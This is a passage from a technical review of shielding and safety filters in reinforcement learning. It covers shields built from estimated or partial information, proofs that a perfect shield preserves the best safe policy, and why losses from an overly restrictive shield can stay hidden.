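This method is most dangerous when data are scarce. If the intervals are very wide, every action in a state may appear too risky. The shield then allows the actions whose worst-case risk is closest to the threshold, and the theorem no longer applies. In the Pac-Man task, the threshold was 0.01. Even with τ = 0.05, narrowing the margin to that size takes over 18,000 samples of a single action in a single state, so the shield presumably used this fallback for many decisions.

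The shield still helped in experiments. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and averaged all the results and the ten worst. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, at every dataset size. On an icy lake with holes, agents trained on little data never reached the goal, and only those with a shield learned to avoid the holes.

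Another approach starts with no data and improves the shield while the agent learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions exist but not their probabilities. Their program counts the outcomes of the agent's actions and recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

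A worst-case calculation gives similar results for an action that the agent has hardly tried and one that has often gone wrong. If the shield blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would clear the rarely tried action if it is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose completely at random 5% of the time, even from actions that the shield blocks. As a result, nothing guarantees safety during training, even if all the intervals are correct.

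The agent is least protected during the first 1,000 episodes. The shield has no data yet, so almost every action fails the check, and the shield mostly allows whichever actions look safest in a model based on prior assumptions. Even later, only one of the three estimation methods tested has a guarantee for a finite amount of data. That method needs the most data, and in some tasks its intervals never became narrow enough to be useful. The default method approaches the true probabilities only as the number of visits to every transition goes to infinity.

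The trained policies were still often much safer than those of an unshielded agent. In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, the unshielded agent's final policy had a 40.1% risk of an unsafe episode, and the policy with the adaptive shield had none. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the shield reduced the risk from 99.2% to 3.9%.

In an aircraft task, however, the final risk was 8.3%, above the shield's 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found a mediocre route and then collected data mainly along it. This narrowed the intervals there, so the route looked safer than unexplored alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it. When they updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the risk rose to 12.9%.

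The results also depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked. The two roads take 100 steps to follow, and the agent chose the dangerous one whenever the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead. Near the gravity well, the risk was 47.1% when the shield looked 6 steps ahead and 1.5% when it looked 200 steps ahead.

Some methods start without a model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that infers an automaton from the agent's experience and computes the shield from it. The program merges situations that have led to similar results, so the shield can sometimes block a harmful action that the agent has never tried. But the shield allows actions it has no evidence about, because otherwise the agent could not explore. It considerably reduced violations during training, but it cannot prevent the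 first violation of a new kind.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

Sensors can also be accurate but incomplete. A drone in fog, for instance, may have only a rough estimate of its position. The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which several states can produce the same observation. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

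If the shield allows no risk, it doesn't need these probabilities. Carr and colleagues instead use the set of states the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each action, their program collects all states the action could have led to from any state in the set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation.

For example, in the row of five cells from the section on verification, "right" is safe in cell 1 but not in cell 2. If the agent doesn't know which of the two it is in, the shield has to block "right". "Left" leads to cell 1 from either cell, so after one move left the set of possible cells contains only cell 1, and the shield can allow "right" again.

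When an agent can't fully observe the state, verification has to solve the game on sets of possible states rather than check each state separately. Suppose an agent stands before two doors and can't observe which of them hides a pit. It could stay safe if it knew where the pit was, but neither door is safe in both cases. With n states, there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, which is more than a million for n = 20.

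*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) reduces the work by looking for a large part of the winning region instead of all of it. The resulting shield may block some safe actions, but it never allows an unsafe one. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) combines smaller shields, each of which only has to handle sets up to a limited size.

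Carr and colleagues also consider specifications that require the agent to reach a goal while avoiding bad states. For these, the model must contain all the real transitions and no others. A transition that exists only in the model does no harm if the agent only has to avoid danger, but it could be the model's only route to the goal. If the agent also keeps trying every allowed action, it will reach the goal with probability 1, though the theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

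The experiments also included agents that received the set of possible states but had no shield. This information helped them learn, but they still made unsafe choices because the set describes where an agent may be now, not where its next action may lead.

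## When does the agent still find the best safe policy?

Even a shield that allows only one safe action in each state guarantees safety, so the guarantee doesn't determine how well the trained agent performs. For shields that allow no risk, a short argument shows when learning with the shield leads to the best safe policy.

### The argument in three steps

1. Every policy that uses only allowed actions is safe.
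2. If the shield is maximally permissive, every safe policy uses only allowed actions.
3. The environment with only the allowed actions is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that finds the best policy in every MDP also finds the best one here.

Steps 1 and 2 together mean that the safe policies are exactly the policies on the allowed actions. The policy with the highest return on the allowed actions is therefore the best safe policy, and by step 3 the agent learns it. If V(s) is the highest expected return that a safe policy can achieve from state s, then

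V(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where A(s) is the set of allowed actions. This is the usual equation for the best policy in an MDP, with a shorter list of actions.

In the row of five cells from the section on verification, cells 1 to 3 each offer two actions, so there are eight policies that pick one fixed action per cell. The shield allows both actions in cell 1 but only "left" in cells 2 and 3, which leaves two policies. The other six go right in cell 2 or cell 3 and may then end up in cell 5. The better of the two remaining policies is therefore the best safe one, whatever the rewards are.

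A policy that always goes left in cell 1 but would go right in cell 3 is safe if the agent starts in cell 1, because the agent never reaches cell 3. Step 2 is therefore true only of policies that have to be safe from every state in the winning region. Requiring this doesn't reduce the agent's return, since changing the unused choice in cell 3 to "left" doesn't affect the return from cell 1.

In step 3, when the safety rule concerns a sequence of events, the restricted problem is an ordinary MDP only if the learner also receives the shield's state, as under masking.

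When the specification tolerates some risk, a list of allowed actions generally can't preserve every safe policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the result to this case by using a risk budget.

### When a maximally permissive shield exists

For safety properties, the backward algorithm yields a maximally permissive shield whenever the agent can be safe at all. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) describes this result as well known, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that this shield is unique.

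Liveness requirements are different because they can leave the agent with no best policy. Wen and colleagues show this with a two-state game, retold here with a drone. The drone earns 10 for every step it begins in the air and nothing on the ground. It must land eventually, but there is no deadline. With a discount factor of 0.9, landing in the first step earns 10, landing in the tenth earns about 65, and landing in the fiftieth earns about 99.5. Each further step in the air adds a little, and the total approaches 100. A drone that never lands would earn exactly 100, but it would violate the requirement. Every policy that satisfies the requirement therefore earns less than another that also satisfies it but lands later, so none is best.

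The same drone has no maximally permissive shield. If the shield always allows both hovering and landing, the drone may hover forever. If it allows 50 steps of hovering and then forces a landing, the drone is sure to land, but the shield rules out the acceptable policy of landing one step later. Raising the limit to 51 allows that policy but still rules out landing one step after the new limit.

A weaker kind of shield is always available in a finite game that the agent can win. Wen and colleagues note that it can be built by combining all the winning policies that need no memory. This may not help the drone much. Without memory, it must make the same choice at every step in the air, so its only winning policy is to land at once, which earns 10.

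*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) also deals with requirements that may have no most permissive strategy. It uses penalties to measure how permissive strategies are and looks for one that is among the most permissive. Dräger and colleagues later took a similar approach for probabilistic systems.

Some requirements that look like liveness properties are safety properties in a particular environment. Suppose the drone's battery lasts 30 steps, and a drone with an empty battery crashes. "The drone eventually lands" then amounts to "the battery is never empty in the air", which is a safety property, so a maximally permissive shield exists. Wen and colleagues report that a maximally permissive strategy exists for a requirement if and only if the requirement can be replaced with a safety property, given the environment's behaviour.

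Wen and colleagues use these facts to prove an early version of the optimality result. For formulas that refer only to the present step and the next one, their method computes a maximally permissive strategy and then learns the best policy within it. Because they treat the environment as an opponent, they rate each policy by the lowest return that the environment can force, and their learning algorithm assumes that the environment always makes its most harmful move. If it doesn't, another safe policy may have a higher expected return. The same shield would allow that policy too, because the shield doesn't depend on the measure of performance.

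One of their experiments is a rare case in which the optimum is known. It uses the two robots described earlier, on a four-by-four grid. The learner's robot earns 1 whenever its move leaves it diagonal to the other robot, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it needs at least k moves to get there, its return can't exceed 0.9ᵏ / (1 − 0.9), which is the return for staying diagonal forever from then on. It never needs more than three moves, so the upper limits are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learned values converged to these four numbers, so no safe policy could have done better.

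### Perfect safety filters

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove the result for expected return and for continuous states and actions. Their shield replaces unsafe actions instead of masking them. They call it a perfect safety filter if it has two properties:

- Whatever action the agent proposes, the filter outputs a safe one.
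- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter doesn't change it.

Here, an action is safe if every possible outcome lies in the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever. This set is the continuous counterpart of the winning region.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays the same over time, and that every training run starts inside the safe set. The transition probabilities and rewards must not change over time either, and the rewards must be bounded. (There are also technical conditions, for example that the safe set is closed.) Three conclusions follow:

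- The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges on MDPs with these properties also converges when the filter is part of the environment.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof of the last conclusion compares two versions of the equation for V(s). For the best safe policy, the maximum is over the safe actions. In the filtered environment, the maximum is over all actions, but the filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. Suppose a state has two safe actions, with values 3 and 5, and one unsafe action. The filter replaces the unsafe action with one of the safe ones, so choosing it yields a value of 3 or 5, and the maximum is 5 in both versions.

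The two equations are therefore the same, and they have only one solution. If two different functions both solved the equation, applying its right-hand side to each would leave the difference between them unchanged. But discounting shrinks it to at most γ times its size, and γ is below 1.

The example also shows why the filter needs its second property. A filter that replaced the action worth 5 with the one worth 3 would be just as safe, but the best return in the filtered environment would drop to 3.

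Oh and colleagues proved that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach. They present this as the first such proof, which slightly overstates its novelty, because Wen and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for finite games ten years earlier. The extension to continuous systems is still useful because most robots are continuous. The error bound is also useful because a real algorithm stops at some distance from the optimum, and the theorem shows that a perfect filter doesn't increase that distance.

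### Experiments with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the "Goal" task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the "Circle" task, it earned more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to the line, and it had to avoid touching the wall.

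Oh and colleagues could not compute a perfect filter for the car. They say exact computation doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have 72 in the first task and 40 in the second. Instead, they trained neural networks to estimate how safe each state is and to steer the car out of danger, and built two filters from these networks.

The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate of whether the car is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the car taking the proposed action and then following the emergency policy for up to 100 steps. It accepts the action only if the car comes to a stop without an accident. Since the obstacles don't move, a stopped car stays safe, so an accepted action is safe in the simulated world even if the networks are inaccurate.

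The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. Oh and colleagues compared them with an unfiltered SAC agent, whose run ended at any violation, and with constrained policy optimisation. They trained each method with five random seeds, and each training run lasted 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task.

The car never violated a constraint in either task with the rollout-based filter. It had some violations with the value-based filter, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, both filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC, while constrained policy optimisation caught up only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than the others, including constrained policy optimisation after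 extra training.

These results agree with the theorem but don't test it directly, because neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based filter has the first property of a perfect filter but may lack the second, because it rejects a safe action whenever the emergency policy fails to stop the car afterwards, even if a better emergency policy could. The value-based filter can both accept unsafe actions and reject safe ones. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for it and kept the ones with the highest return and the fewest violations, so its results make it look somewhat better than it is.

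The best safe return in these tasks is also unknown, unlike in the grid with two robots. But the Circle results show that some agents fell short of it. The agent with the value-based filter earned less than the agent with the rollout-based filter, and the best safe policy earns at least as much as the latter.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving policy. The filters' networks had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, at least 13 times as many as the driving policy. Training such a filter for a real car without accidents would need either a good simulator or a model.

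### Safe actions worked out from images

The learner may need far more information than the shield. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* addresses this case with an agent that learns from images. A proof assistant verifies a rule that uses the positions of the agent and the obstacles to determine which actions are safe. A neural network, the object detector, reads those positions from the image. If the rule rejects the agent's action, the program picks a safe action at random.

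Training the detector takes little data because the program generates training images by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. The detector can be inexact as long as its error has a known limit, which the verified rule adds to the safety distance. For the train that needs 230.4 metres of track to accelerate safely, an error of up to 2 metres would raise the required measured distance to 232.4 metres.

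The learner receives the whole image, so it can respond to things that the detector ignores. In one test environment, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os. The detector finds only the agent and the Os, because the Xs affect the reward but not safety.

According to the optimality proof, the highest return the agent can earn when the program replaces its unsafe actions equals the highest return of any safe policy. A policy that proposes only safe actions earns the same with and without the safety check, and any policy with the check behaves like some safe policy. For example, suppose a policy chooses an unsafe action with probability 0.6 and each of two safe actions with probability 0.2. The program replaces the unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, which adds 0.3 to the probability of each safe action, so the agent chooses each half the time.

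However, the proof defines a safe policy as one whose every action passes the check. It doesn't show that the check accepts every action that is really safe. Oh and colleagues object that the paper never establishes that its safe set is the largest possible. For example, at a true and measured distance of 231 metres, the train could safely accelerate, but the rule forbids it because of the extra 2 metres. The theorem therefore guarantees the best policy among those the rule accepts, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

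The theorem is also worded too broadly. It assumes that the learning algorithm converges in the original environment and concludes that it converges with the safety check in place. But the check creates a different environment, where the algorithm might not converge. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an algorithm that converges on all MDPs of the relevant kind.

The experiments compared ordinary PPO with PPO behind the safety check. The table gives the median of at least four training runs:

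| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with check | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the last environment, hitting an obstacle scatters new dirt, which the agent can collect for a reward. An agent without a shield could therefore gain reward by behaving unsafely. But neither agent learned this task or the goal-reaching task well, so their similar rewards on these tasks are weak evidence about the best policy, although the safety results are much clearer.

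### Convergence in practice

All these optimality results describe the end of learning. None gives the number of steps needed to get close to the best safe policy, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

The results also depend on every condition the learning algorithm needs to converge, such as those for Q-learning in the first section. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions must also hold in the filtered environment. Deep learning algorithms generally don't meet them. A neural network shares its weights among all states, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and training may settle on a policy that small changes can't improve but larger ones could. For instance, the convergence proof for SAC assumes exact calculations, whereas Oh and colleagues used neural networks in their experiments.

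*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies shields that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. A designer can place this correction in the environment, where the learner doesn't see it, or build it into the policy network, so that training takes its effect into account. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases, but add that this result gives little practical guidance when states and actions are continuous, because algorithms rarely find the optimal policy there.

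The agent can miss the best safe action because many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. When the train has 225 metres of track left, the shield reduces any acceleration above 0.24 metres per second squared to 0.24. Suppose the best acceleration is 0.1, perhaps because it saves energy, but the agent proposes 0.5. Proposing 0.4 or 0.6 would have the same result, so the slope of the estimated return is zero. Many algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy by following this slope, so the train keeps accelerating at 0.24, although the shield would have allowed 0.1.

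If the correction is part of the environment, errors in the learned estimates can help, because an imprecise estimate is rarely perfectly flat in the blocked direction. If it is part of the policy network, the slope in that direction is always zero. Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions with the algorithm TD3 on four tasks, with seven training runs each. With the correction inside the policy network, several runs failed to converge on the three harder tasks, which were flying a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. With the correction in the environment, they saw no such failures.

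Adding a training penalty that grows with the size of the correction largely solved the problem. The penalty favors lowering the train's proposal from 0.5 to 0.24, and from there the train can learn that 0.1 is better. In principle, the penalty doesn't change which policy is best, because a policy that proposes only safe actions incurs no penalty.

In practice it can still lower the return. Markgraf and colleagues also tested A2C, whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return, possibly because random variation puts some proposed actions outside the safe range even when the average proposal is ideal. The penalty would then drive the agent farther from the obstacles than necessary.

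### The best safe policy may still earn less

Even an agent that reaches the best safe policy may earn less than an unrestricted one, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* notes. Oh and colleagues write that the supposed trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent". This is easy to misread, because their theorem compares learning behind a perfect filter with the best safe policy and doesn't compare the best safe policy with the best policy overall.

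In the same environment with the same rewards, the best shielded policy can't get more reward than the best unshielded policy, because an unshielded agent could choose the same actions. When a shielded agent gets more reward, as in the Circle and cruise-control tasks, the unshielded agent must not have learned an optimal policy. These results are good evidence that a shield can help an agent learn, but they don't measure how much the safety constraint lowers the highest achievable reward.

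The reward the agent gives up by staying safe depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. In the drone example from the first section, the agent gives up 0.99 per delivery when the gap's reward is 10, and 9,981 when the gap's reward is 10,000.

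## Why can it settle on a worse policy, by an unknown amount?

An agent can learn the best safe policy only if the shield allows it, and many practical shields block part of it. The agent then settles on the best policy among those that remain. The optimality gap, which is the return of the best safe policy minus the return of the learned one, is the sum of two losses:

- Shield loss = best safe return − best return possible under the shield
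- Learning loss = best return possible under the shield − return of the learned policy

More training or a better algorithm can reduce the learning loss but not the shield loss. Oh and colleagues' theorem from the previous section assumes a filter with no shield loss, so only the learning loss remains. They note that an overly restrictive safe set may keep the agent from performing well.

### Dropping an action without knowing its reward

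Shield loss can be arbitrarily large even when the agent makes only two decisions. In Junges and colleagues' example from the section on small risks, the agent chooses a or b in s₀ and c or d in s₁, and the risk threshold is 0.3. Only the combination of a and c exceeds the threshold, so a safe list of allowed actions has to leave out a or c.

Suppose the agent visits s₀ once, at the start. It earns R > 1 for taking a, 1 for taking b, and nothing for any other action. The best safe policy takes a in s₀ and d in s₁, and its return is R.

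| The list leaves out | Best remaining policy | Return | Shield loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | a, then d | R | 0 |
| a | b, then c or d | 1 | R − 1 |

Both lists are safe, and no action can be added to either. If R is 2, the agent gets 1 less reward with the list that omits action *a* than with the other list. If R is a million, it gets 999,999 less, so the loss has no upper limit.

Verification can't determine which action to drop, because the solver's constraints contain only the transition probabilities and the threshold. In the prototype of Junges and colleagues, the order in which the program tries the actions determines which one is dropped. A fixed rule such as "always keep a" wouldn't solve the problem. If c were the only action with a reward, and b could lead to s₁, the list without c would be the bad one.

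When more actions conflict, the choice of which to allow is less likely to include the most rewarding one by luck. In the chain from Könighofer and colleagues, a memoryless list can allow the risky action B in only one of the four states. If B earns a high reward in only one of them, three of the four possible lists block it there.

The penalties of Dräger and colleagues give the designer some influence, because a high penalty for forbidding action a makes the solver keep it. But choosing the penalties well requires guessing the rewards. A designer who wrongly expects c to be the valuable action will steer the solver towards dropping a.

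Shields with memory face the same problem. In Heck and colleagues' coin example, the agent can take a fatal action on the left or on the right, and its total risk must not exceed 0.5. For every number p between 0 and 1, there is a saturated shield that allows the fatal action with probability up to p on one side and up to 1 − p on the other. Each of these infinitely many shields would become unsafe if it allowed anything more, and which is best depends on the rewards.

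Heck and colleagues build their shields from a record of the agent's proposals, and they warn that less useful choices added early can keep out useful ones later. This seems especially concerning when the shield grows during training, because the earliest proposals come from an agent that has learned very little.

### Requirements without a deadline

The drone from the previous section, which has to land eventually, has no maximally permissive shield. Wen and colleagues measured how much worse this kind of incompleteness can make the learned policy.

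This example adds a requirement to the four-by-four grid from the previous section, where the learner's robot earns rewards for being diagonal to the other robot. The learner's robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners forever if the other robot keeps returning to the other two.

This should barely reduce the robot's reward, because it may put off its next visit for any finite number of moves and collect rewards in the meantime. But the learned values were lower than before, which Wen and colleagues attribute to winning strategies that their permissive strategy had left out. The learning algorithm is a less likely cause, because it had found the optimum on the same grid without the corners.

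In a further experiment, the loss shrank as the shield allowed more. On a three-by-three grid, the robot had to keep returning to either of two corners. Wen and colleagues first computed a permissive strategy without memory, then six others that count the robot's moves since its last visit and keep the count below a limit. A higher limit allows everything a lower one does, and more.

The robot earns at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so no strategy can have a value above 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The table gives the highest learned value over all starting positions:

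| Limit on the count | Learned value | Distance from 10 | Learning time (seconds) | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter | 5.74 | 4.26 | 9.9 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 1.91 | 9.7 | 190,000 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 1.13 | 16.0 | 330,000 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 27.3 | 550,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 0.54 | 41.5 | 830,000 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 0.30 | 83.9 | 1,720,000 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 0.14 | 275.9 | 5,340,000 |

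All seven strategies keep the robot from colliding and make it return to the corners, yet the best earns 72% more than the worst. Wen and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between performance and computation, which is true of the lower rows, where raising the limit from 14 to 20 adds only 0.16 to the value and more than triples the learning time. But going from no counter to a limit of 4 removes more than half of the shortfall and takes no extra time, so a quick computation doesn't always require a poor shield.

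### Policies that need memory or chance

The strategy without a counter did so badly because it had to treat every visit to a situation alike. When some risk is allowed, the best safe policy may need memory. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say this is because rewards count for less the later they come, while an accident counts the same whenever it happens.

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step. A risky action earns 10 but has a 0.1 probability of causing an accident that ends the run. A safe action earns 1. The risk threshold is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Always taking the safe action earns a discounted total of 10. Taking the risky action at the first step and the safe one afterwards earns 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 18.1 on average and just meets the threshold.

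No memoryless policy can do this. A memoryless policy that takes the risky action with any positive probability keeps taking it at that rate until an accident happens, so its total risk is 1. The best safe policy without memory therefore earns 10, which is 8.1 less than is possible without the restriction.

Junges and colleagues note that safe policies that choose at random can do better than every deterministic safe policy. Their example can illustrate this with made-up probabilities that reproduce the risk of 0.36 for a with c. Action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4; otherwise the run ends harmlessly. From s₁, c leads to the bad state with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4. Actions a and c each earn 10, the other actions earn nothing, and rewards are not discounted.

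The best safe policy without randomness takes a and then d, and earns 10. An agent that takes a and then tosses a coin between c and d has a risk of

0.6 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3

which is exactly the threshold. It earns 10 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 13 on average. A list that allows or forbids whole actions can't permit this policy, because if it allowed both a and c, the agent could take c every time.

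A list could instead contain probability distributions over actions, but there are infinitely many to choose from. Junges and colleagues suggest considering only a fixed number of them per state. Dräger and colleagues allow the list itself to vary at random, and prove that a most permissive list of this kind doesn't always exist. The solver may then be able to improve a list again and again without ever reaching a best one. (The risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids these restrictions.)

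Heck and colleagues compared shields with and without memory, using agents trained to earn reward without regard to safety. In the large drone environment, the memoryless shield allowed no more of the agent's choices than a zero-risk shield. In the small corridor with a threshold of 0.1, it allowed 2% of them, while the shield with memory allowed 20%. But in the power-management task, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more, 92% against 91%. A memoryless shield can apply one approval to every visit to a state, whereas a shield with memory needs a separate approval for each history.

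These figures are shares of allowed choices, not returns. An agent that loses most of its choices may still find a good policy among the rest, or it may lose the one choice required for a good policy.

### Models more pessimistic than the world

A shield can be maximally permissive in its model and still block actions that are safe in reality. The train on a track of unknown slope, from the section on verification, is a simple example. At 20 metres per second, it has to start slowing down 250 metres before the stopping point instead of 200. On level track, this extra caution adds 2.5 seconds to every stop, because the last 250 metres take 25 seconds instead of 22.5.

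Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that treating the environment as an opponent may be too conservative. How much reward the agent loses depends on whether the caution interferes with its task. Their shield against a hostile second drone seems to have reduced reward very little, since the shielded agent collected about as much as the unshielded one eventually did.

A shield that relies on estimated probabilities is pessimistic where data are scarce. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the error in the learned model.

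The proof can also introduce pessimism. Anderson, Verma and colleagues studied this in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), using ten control tasks with continuous states and actions. For each task, they built a worst-case model by hand, replacing curved functions such as sines with straight upper and lower bounds. Their shield consists of a simple fallback policy and a set of states in which that policy provably stays safe. It accepts the agent's action if every possible outcome lies in this set, and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

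The proof covers only one fallback, so the set it proves safe may be much smaller than the winning region. A car whose fallback brakes gently must stay far behind the car in front, even if harder braking would also be safe. Anderson and colleagues therefore let their program improve the fallback during training and prove a new set safe each time.

They compared this method with a version that kept the original shield throughout. Updating the shield improved performance on four of the ten tasks, and greatly improved it on two of them, a mountain car and a noisy road. The trained policies also behaved differently. In cruise control, the agent with the fixed shield was the first to slow down behind the car in front. On a course with an obstacle, its path bent visibly where the shield intervened.

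Both versions used the same worst-case model, so the comparison measures only the loss from the narrow safe set. It doesn't measure any loss from the model's worst-case assumptions, which affected both versions. On the other six tasks, updating the shield brought no clear advantage, which suggests that a hand-made shield is sometimes good enough.

### A stricter requirement is a different kind of loss

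An agent may also earn less reward because the designer set a stricter safety requirement. This doesn't count as shield loss, because the best safe policy is defined as the best one that meets that requirement.

The wind experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, described in the section on small risks, illustrates the distinction. With the zero-risk shield, the drone took the longest route, around a building. Its final reward was lower than with the risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, which left the route between the buildings open.

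The zero-risk shield blocks an action only if even the safest behaviour afterwards leaves some risk of a crash within 20 steps. No policy that is certain never to crash could take such an action, so the shield loss is zero, and this lower reward doesn't come from a fault in the shield. The designer could open the route between the buildings only by accepting some risk, not by improving the shield.

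In the example with rewards R and 1, by contrast, the policy "a, then d" meets the requirement, but the agent can't follow it because the list omits a. This restriction reduces the agent's reward by R − 1 without providing any safety that the specification requires.

We can only tell the two kinds of loss apart if we know what the designer wanted. In the experiment of Wen and colleagues, the strategy with a limit of 20 has a shield loss if the robot only has to return to a corner eventually. If the designer wants it back within that limit, the same strategy is maximally permissive, and 9.86 is what the requirement allows. Similarly, a designer may choose a zero-risk shield only because shields for small risks are hard to compute. That shield is incomplete relative to the risk the designer would accept.

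### Losses from the learner

The wind experiment also contains a learning loss. The unshielded drone could have flown the same routes as the drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, but its learning algorithm hadn't found a policy as good as theirs, so it ended training with a lower reward.

A shield can also add to the learning loss. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a restrictive shield may hinder the exploration an agent needs to find the best policy, even if the shield allows that policy. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues derive a bound on the learner's shortfall that grows with the probability that the shield intervenes. When the fallback acts, the action doesn't depend on the neural network, so the network learns nothing useful from the result.

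How the program enforces the shield also matters. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* warns against one obvious method, rescaling the probabilities of the safe actions to add up to 1 and sampling from them. The agent then isn't sampling from the distribution it learned, which may interfere with training. Under projection, flat slopes can trap the agent, as described in the previous section.

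Experiments can put a lower bound on the learning loss. If a different algorithm or a longer run gets more reward under the same shield, the earlier policy's learning loss was at least the difference. If nothing gets more reward, the learning loss may be close to zero, but the shield loss could still be any size.

### Why the gap stays hidden

When the list omits *a*, the agent earns 1 in every run that follows its best policy, and its learning curve levels off at 1, whether R is 2 or a million. The agent never takes *a*, so the states it visits, the actions it takes and the rewards it receives don't depend on R. No statistical analysis of its experience can therefore estimate how much reward the agent loses because of the shield.

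The agent can settle on a worse policy because verification fixes the allowed actions before anyone knows the rewards, and the agent then never tries a blocked action. This same order makes the method safe. A flat learning curve is evidence that the agent has converged within the allowed set, but it doesn't show whether a policy outside that set would earn more, or how much more.

A model checker could prove the shield incomplete by confirming that "a, then d" has an acceptable risk even though the list excludes it. But putting a number on the loss requires knowing R, or at least an upper limit on it.

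We also can't determine how much worse the policy is by training an unshielded agent for comparison. That agent may earn more reward because it takes unsafe actions, or less because it learns badly, as the unshielded drone did in the wind experiment. Training it would also cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

Comparing two safe shields is more informative, because if the agent can earn more under one, the other has a shield loss of at least the difference. Wen and colleagues could go further because they had set the reward themselves and knew that no strategy could earn more than 10. Someone who had computed only the strategy without a counter would have seen the value converge to 5.74 within ten seconds, with no sign that 8.09 was available for the same effort.

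Junges and colleagues provide a rare look at the size of the gap when the rewards are unknown at first. Their agents minimise a cost, so lower is better. After learning on a first safe list, the program calculates the lowest cost that any policy could have, safe or not, using the lowest possible cost for every action the agent hasn't yet tried. The true optimum appears in the table for comparison, but a user of the method wouldn't know it:

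| Task | Cost learned on the first list | Lowest cost the program could not rule out | True optimum among safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a janitor | 88.6 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Machine following a line, smaller version | 717.1 | 715.4 | 716.0 |
| Machine following a line, larger version | 968.2 | 964.8 | 966.0 |
| Explorer with unreliable radio, smaller version | 113.3 | 0.3 | 54.5 |
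| Explorer with unreliable radio, larger version | 163.1 | 0.42 | 72.9 |

In the janitor task, the first list contained a policy with the lowest safe cost, but the program couldn't confirm this because it hadn't ruled out a cost as low as 84. For the line-following machine, the loss was less than 0.3%. The explorer's first policies cost more than twice as much as necessary. The program's lower limit on cost was of little use there because the calculation allows an explorer that never uses its radio, which consumes very little energy but is unsafe.

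## Can the loss be bounded or removed?

Any limit on the rewards also limits the loss. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, every return lies between 0 and 10, so a bad shield can't reduce the agent's return by more than 10. In the example with rewards R and 1, the loss had no upper limit only because R had none. But this limit is the same for every shield, good or bad. One can get a tighter limit by searching through many shields or proving something about a particular one. Other methods try to remove the loss by changing the shield to allow more actions while the agent learns.

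### Searching through the safe lists

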